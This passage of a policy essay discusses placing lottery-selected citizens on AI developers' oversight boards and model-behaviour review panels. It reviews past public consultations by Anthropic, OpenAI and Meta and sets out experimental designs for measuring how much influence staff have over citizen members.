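A developer may also fear that its secrets will leak, but it can set conditions for access, as OpenAI does for the four outside research groups working inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* outlines the rules for these groups, which cover a secure workplace, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Lottery members could read sensitive documents under similar conditions, and Japan's lay judges already accept lifelong secrecy about their deliberations. However, background checks would exclude some of the people drawn, probably more often those with family abroad or a criminal record, and make the group less like the public.

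Vague secrecy rules could do more damage than strict ones. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that unclear rules leave employees afraid to speak. They wrote it a week after OpenAI dismissed them from their safety jobs and were in a dispute with the company, but their point applies even more to a lottery member who has no lawyer and has never worked in the industry. Someone unsure whether a public objection would break the law will probably keep quiet. The rules should therefore list what members may disclose and guarantee their right to say publicly that they voted against a decision.

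A lottery member's legal liability depends on which body they join. Shareholders can sue a company's directors. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation protects its directors from investor suits over safety decisions that do not put shareholders first. Companies can also insure their directors and pay their legal costs. A person drawn by lot might still refuse a seat that could expose them to lawsuits. A director would also have to weigh shareholders' financial interests, which can conflict with speaking for the public. Putting lottery members on a separate trust or committee would avoid some of these problems, but might give them less say in the final decision.

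Lottery selection slows a standing board less than it might seem to, because the board trains its members once and doesn't need a new draw for each release. Appointing experts also takes time. The Commission published its call, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, in June 2025 and appointed the panel almost a year later. The two-of-three rule could still delay an urgent release, such as a fix for a security flaw. One compromise is a veto that lasts two weeks, after which a simple majority can approve the release if it publishes its reasons.

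The hardest objection to answer is that lottery seats would be decorative. A company could point to the citizens on its board while making the real decisions elsewhere, as happened in French towns where officials met before the formal session. Even full legal power may not be enough. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Lottery members with no standing in the industry are unlikely to withstand that kind of pressure any better.

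A well-meaning company can't fully answer the concern that its lottery members are there for show, but it can make the problem easy to detect. It can publish how often lottery members disagreed with the others at the start of a discussion and how often the result changed. If the numbers stay near zero for two years, either the cases are easy or the lottery members have little influence, and the members' private scores would help to show which. Members could also resign in public, as some did from Ostbelgien's council. A company that creates lottery seats but refuses to let members dissent openly probably cares more about appearing to consult the public than about the members' advice.

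### Elected, appointed and union seats, or a separate citizens' body

Elected members would have a mandate that voters can withdraw, which lottery members lack. But it is unclear who should elect the people overseeing a company whose products are used around the world. Facebook once let its users vote on policy changes. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, far fewer than the 30 per cent of roughly one billion users needed to make the result binding, and Facebook then ended the votes. Low turnout would also make it easier for a company, or a well-organised campaign, to get its own candidates elected.

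Appointed public-interest members could start work sooner than lottery members and would need less training. Their independence would depend on who appointed them, which is the weakness of the existing boards. A government could make the appointments instead of the developer, but it may be one of the developer's customers or want a faster release than the public does.

Employees know the systems better than any outsider and would notice if an executive left something out, but they also have their own interests. Current and former employees and investors together held 47 per cent of OpenAI's shares after its 2025 restructuring, and employees helped force the board to take Altman back. Employees who disagree with the company, on the other hand, may fear for their jobs, as the letter from the dismissed safety staff suggests. Union representatives would have some protection from that. German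 law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 staff. The shareholders' side can choose the chair, however, who has a second vote to break ties, so even a bloc with half the seats can lose every contested decision.

The remaining option is to leave the board unchanged and create a separate citizens' body whose recommendations the board must answer in public, as in Ostbelgien. A body of 50 or 100 people can reflect the population far better than three people can, and officials would not outnumber the citizens as they write their recommendations. The citizens would need less confidential information because they would discuss general policy, such as what evidence a developer should have before releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon. But the board would answer weeks or months later, and the citizens would never see the confidential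 test results behind a particular release.

The evidence is better for a separate citizens' body than for lottery seats on the board. Ostbelgien's assemblies kept control of their own text, while three lottery members on a board would resemble the minorities whose influence researchers have found hardest to detect. A separate body would suit most of a developer's policies. Lottery seats make more sense for decisions that a company can't discuss in public, and only if the lottery members can delay those decisions. A company could have both, with the citizens' body questioning the lottery members once a year. It should not expect them to act as the body's delegates, since delegates at the Conference on the Future of Europe quickly lost touch with the people who sent them.

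## Lottery members on panels that review AI model behaviour

A model-behaviour review panel judges samples of a model's answers or actions, or the written rules the model should follow. For example, members might score four possible replies to a user who asks how many painkillers are safe to take in a day. This gives the panel steadier work than an oversight board, which may vote on only a few releases a year.

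The rules matter because developers train models on them. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the company's rulebook for its Claude models as a crucial part of training that directly shapes their behaviour. Anthropic lists people inside and outside the company, and several Claude models, as contributors to that rulebook, *Claude's Constitution*. OpenAI uses its equivalent, the Model Spec, to guide training, evaluation and governance.

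A panel can review the rules a model is meant to follow or the answers it gives, and both have drawbacks. Rules stay in force for a long time, but two people can agree on a rule and then disagree about what it requires. A panel that judges only rules also can't tell whether the model follows them, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes doesn't. Answers are concrete, but the company may have replaced the model by the time the panel reports.

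### How companies have consulted the public

No developer appears to have given lottery members seats on such a panel, but several have asked the public about similar questions.

| Consultation | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults | Voted on rules for a chatbot or proposed their own |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Discussed how chatbots should treat users |
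| Belgian government, 2024 | 60 residents of Belgium | Spent three weekends on AI in general |
| Meta, 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked possible answers to prompts |
| Meta, 2025 | 261 people in India | Discussed AI glasses |
| Six companies, 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | Discussed AI agents |
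| Anthropic, 2026 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users | Described their hopes and fears about AI |

Anthropic's 2023 experiment linked the public's votes to a model most directly. Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on other people's statements and adding new ones (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The researchers turned the results into a set of rules and trained a model on them. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, compared this model with one trained on the company's own principles. The public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics. But it was an experimental model. According to Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3, the exercise led to one new principle in Claude 3's rules, on respect for disability rights.

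OpenAI asked people to judge answers instead of rules. Its staff chose prompts on which opinions were likely to differ and produced four answers to each. Each participant ranked the answers to between five and twenty prompts, gave reasons and wrote their own criteria. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time with a reasoning model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree about half the time, so 80 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI also notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the ranking model. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had learned about people's preferences rather than people's approval of the Spec.

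The disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, describes OpenAI's response to some of them. OpenAI changed the Spec to make clear that the model may write political material for a broad audience whatever the topic, party or politician. Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, and a large share wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI adopted neither proposal at that stage, citing the danger of large-scale political targeting and the need for better safeguards.

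Meta has held its "community forums" with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab since 2022. Meta says participants study briefing papers, talk in software-moderated online groups of eight to ten, question experts and answer a survey before and after. It credits the 2023 forum with influencing notices that tell users when they are dealing with AI, a more neutral default style for AI agents, and its approach to chatbot memory. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports overwhelming agreement that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. That result suited Meta, which wants to sell personalised products, and nobody outside the company can tell what it would have done without the forum.

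Later results are harder to trace into products. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* and *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* report what participants thought but name no change to any product. Meta held the industry-wide forum with Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Meta says that its forums deal with long-term questions and that using the results takes time. Stanford and Meta have promised to tell past participants what became of their input, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

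The forums changed participants' opinions of AI. In all ten national samples that Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports from 2023 to 2025, the share of people who saw AI as having a positive effect on their lives rose, by between 1.1 percentage points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. A company that pays for such a forum may therefore gain goodwill towards its technology whatever the participants recommend. Indian participants, however, became more cautious about AI glasses, with support for glasses that decide when to record falling from 52.5 to 39.4 per cent.

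Stanford calls the Indian participants a representative sample, but only 18 per cent of them were from rural areas, where most Indians live, and about 45 per cent had a degree. Belgium's selection method came closest to the civic lotteries that fill citizens' assemblies. Wetherall-Grujić (2024), in *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI*, reports that the organisers invited 16,200 people, more than 1,000 of whom were interested, and drew 60, a third of them aged 16 to 24. But the panel advised on European policy in areas such as health, defence and education, and did not judge any model's behaviour.

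Anthropic's 2026 exercise was far larger than the others. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the participants came from 159 countries. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that the company invited people who already used Claude, which leaves out everyone who avoids it, including people whose landlord or employer uses it to make decisions about them.

### Seats beside staff

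In each company's consultation, the public gave its views and the company decided later what to do with them. Participants sometimes questioned experts, but they did not draft or vote with the company's staff. The consultations therefore provide no evidence on whether staff would dominate a joint discussion.

OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed participants' preferences against risks the participants had not been asked to consider, such as mass political manipulation. A lottery member among them could have asked whether the model might help one person write to their brother about an election but refuse to write 100,000 such letters for a campaign. The staff might have had a good answer or found a narrower rule that met both concerns.

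A few lottery members can't represent the public as well as a survey of 1,000 people can, so a company would do best to use both. It could give the members the survey results before the review. This would also make them less isolated, because the rest of the panel couldn't dismiss a member's view as one person's opinion if 700 of the 1,000 people shared it.

### Why ratings make influence easier to measure

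Ireland's Constitutional Convention usually spent one weekend on a topic and then voted once. A review panel makes the same kind of judgement repeatedly, which gives researchers much more data. If twelve members each rate 200 answers privately before and after discussion, the company has 4,800 ratings. It can use them to see how often citizens and staff disagreed at the start, who changed their ratings, and whether the citizens' view ever prevailed.

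The organiser can also run panels of citizens without staff as a control, and assign people at random to these or to mixed panels, as researchers did in Turku. Ratings are hard to compare because one person's 3 may be another person's 4. Asking members to rank several answers, as OpenAI did, avoids this, but rankings can't show whether all the answers were bad.

### An invented example

In an invented example, eight citizens and four staff members rate a set of answers about medicines on a five-point scale. After discussion, the citizens' average rises from 3.0 to 3.6 and the staff's falls from 4.0 to 3.9. The citizens have closed 60 per cent of the initial 1.0-point gap and the staff 10 per cent.

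If every member had given equal weight to everyone's first rating, all twelve would have ended at the panel's starting average, (8 × 3.0 + 4 × 4.0)/12, or about 3.3. The citizens would have closed a third of the gap and the staff two thirds. The staff's views clearly counted for more than their four seats would predict, but the ratings alone can't show why:

- The staff may have given good reasons, for instance that the answers matched what doctors advise.
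- The citizens may have deferred to people who seemed to know the subject.
- The citizens may have learned that staff use 4 for any answer without a serious fault, in which case their opinion of the answers hardly changed.
- The citizens may have persuaded one another.

Control panels without staff help with the last of these. Suppose citizens in those panels also start at 3.0 and end at 3.4. Briefing and discussion among citizens then account for 0.4 of the increase, and the presence of staff for the other 0.2. That 0.2 could still decide the result if answers need an average of 3.5 to pass, because the citizens' ratings average 3.6 in the mixed panel and 3.4 in the control panels.

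A third kind of panel could read the staff's arguments without learning who made them. If its citizens end at 3.5, the arguments account for 0.1 and the staff's presence accounts for the remaining 0.1. The effect of their presence includes deference, but also their ability to answer questions on the spot.

Asking the citizens to re-rate privately some weeks later gives more evidence. If those from the mixed panel still give 3.6, the staff's influence has lasted. If they fall back to 3.4 while the control panels' ratings hold steady, they were probably going along with the staff. Neither result is conclusive, because people forget good arguments and can keep deferring for years.

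New cases are a better test of whether the staff persuaded citizens or citizens only conformed. Suppose the staff argued that a chatbot should state the maximum daily dose of a painkiller because it is printed on the packet. Citizens who accepted that reason should now give higher ratings to similar answers when the information is on a packet, but not to answers about a risky combination of drugs that no packet mentions. Citizens who had only become more lenient to match the staff would rate both kinds of answer higher.

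A small experiment would miss an effect of this size. If the shift in ratings has a standard deviation of 0.2 across panels, a company would need about 16 panels of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. With eight citizens per panel, that is 256 people, about as many as took part in the Indian forum. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,000 people. Showing each panel more answers can't make up for too few panels, because people who sit together influence one another on every answer.

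A cheaper method would be to keep one panel and toss a coin before each session to decide whether the staff attend. But members would still remember the staff's arguments when the staff were absent, so the comparison would probably understate the staff's influence.

### Who chooses the cases

Whoever selects the answers a panel reviews can influence its verdict without attending the discussion. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff's choice of prompts shaped the feedback. Staff also produced the four answers to each prompt, so a participant who disliked all of them could only rank them and explain why in writing.

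Someone outside the company should draw part of the panel's sample at random from real conversations, with the users' consent, to show how the model usually behaves. A random sample would probably miss rare but serious harms. If one answer in 10,000 is seriously harmful, a random sample of 200 has only a 2 per cent chance of including one. The rest of the sample should therefore come from users' complaints and outside researchers, and the lottery members should be able to ask for more cases of a kind that worries them. The panel would have to report the two parts separately, or readers would think the model much worse than it is.

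Judging cases one at a time can also mislead panel members. OpenAI points out that its participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or the risk of users becoming emotionally dependent. Showing the panel several cases that fall under the same rule would make such trade-offs visible, though someone still has to decide which trade-offs to show.

### The rating guide and the summary

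A rating guide tells members what the scores mean, and small choices in it can determine the result. If the guide counts every refusal as unhelpful, a cautious refusal can't score well, however much citizens like it. Control panels won't reveal this, because they use the same guide. The company could let a separate group of citizens write their own guide, have that group and the panel rate the same answers, and publish any difference.

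Outside checks on the briefing materials also help. Academics and non-profit organisations vetted the materials for the 2025 forum on AI agents, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. But Meta sets the criteria for its forums' topics, and even balanced materials can leave out the question that participants would have asked first.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Landemore and Tang (2026) reply in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that evaluators can't reassure a rival company or government if the developers engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that is independent of both. Citizens on a review panel would have the same problem as these evaluators if the company decided which score counts as a pass.

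Summarising participants' views is the last step at which staff can change the result. OpenAI used two methods to turn participants' rankings and comments into proposed rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement and drafted changes. In the other, a researcher read the comments and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the comments supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, and admits that it may have misread their views. A panel could avoid this by voting on the summary before the company sees it. OpenAI published its data, so outsiders can check its interpretation.

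Members who serve for years may come to judge the model's answers as the company does, much as long-serving members of research ethics boards may adopt their institution's outlook. A review panel could test for this by asking members to rate the same 50 answers privately when they join and every six months after that. If members' ratings move towards the staff's while each new intake's first ratings match those of earlier intakes, serving on the panel has changed how members judge. They may have learned something, so the panel would need to ask them for their reasons.

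### One country's panel and a worldwide product

A civic lottery needs a list of people to invite, and no such list covers the world. Views on AI differ widely between countries, so drawing members only from the developer's home country, the obvious alternative, could leave out important perspectives. Before the 2023 forum, 78 per cent of the Brazilian participants said AI had positive effects on their lives, compared with 50 per cent of the Americans. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that participants in Spain and Brazil strongly opposed romantic relationships between people and chatbots, while those in the United States stressed that AI should respect the law.

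OpenAI's sample covered 19 countries but included only people who could read English. Interpreters would allow a wider choice of members, as they did at the Conference on the Future of Europe, but organisers would still have to decide how to divide the seats among countries. Dividing them by number of users would give countries with little access to AI almost no say in how it behaves when it reaches them. Dividing them by population would give India and China about a third of the seats, and many of the members from those countries might never have used the product.

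Mixing countries also raises the problem of majority rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, points out that under Anthropic's 2023 method, principles chosen by most participants would govern the model even for users who disagreed with those principles. With a single worldwide panel, those users could include the people of whole countries.

Separate national panels that rate the same answers would at least show where countries disagree. Stanford treats the five countries in its 2024 forum as independent deliberations, so this can be done. The developer could use one default where the panels agree and let it vary where they don't. OpenAI has raised the possibility of several defaults. But a national majority might want a chatbot that refuses to discuss a minority's rights, and the minority's members would have to use it too. The developer would need some rules that no national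 panel could change, and people from many countries should help write them.
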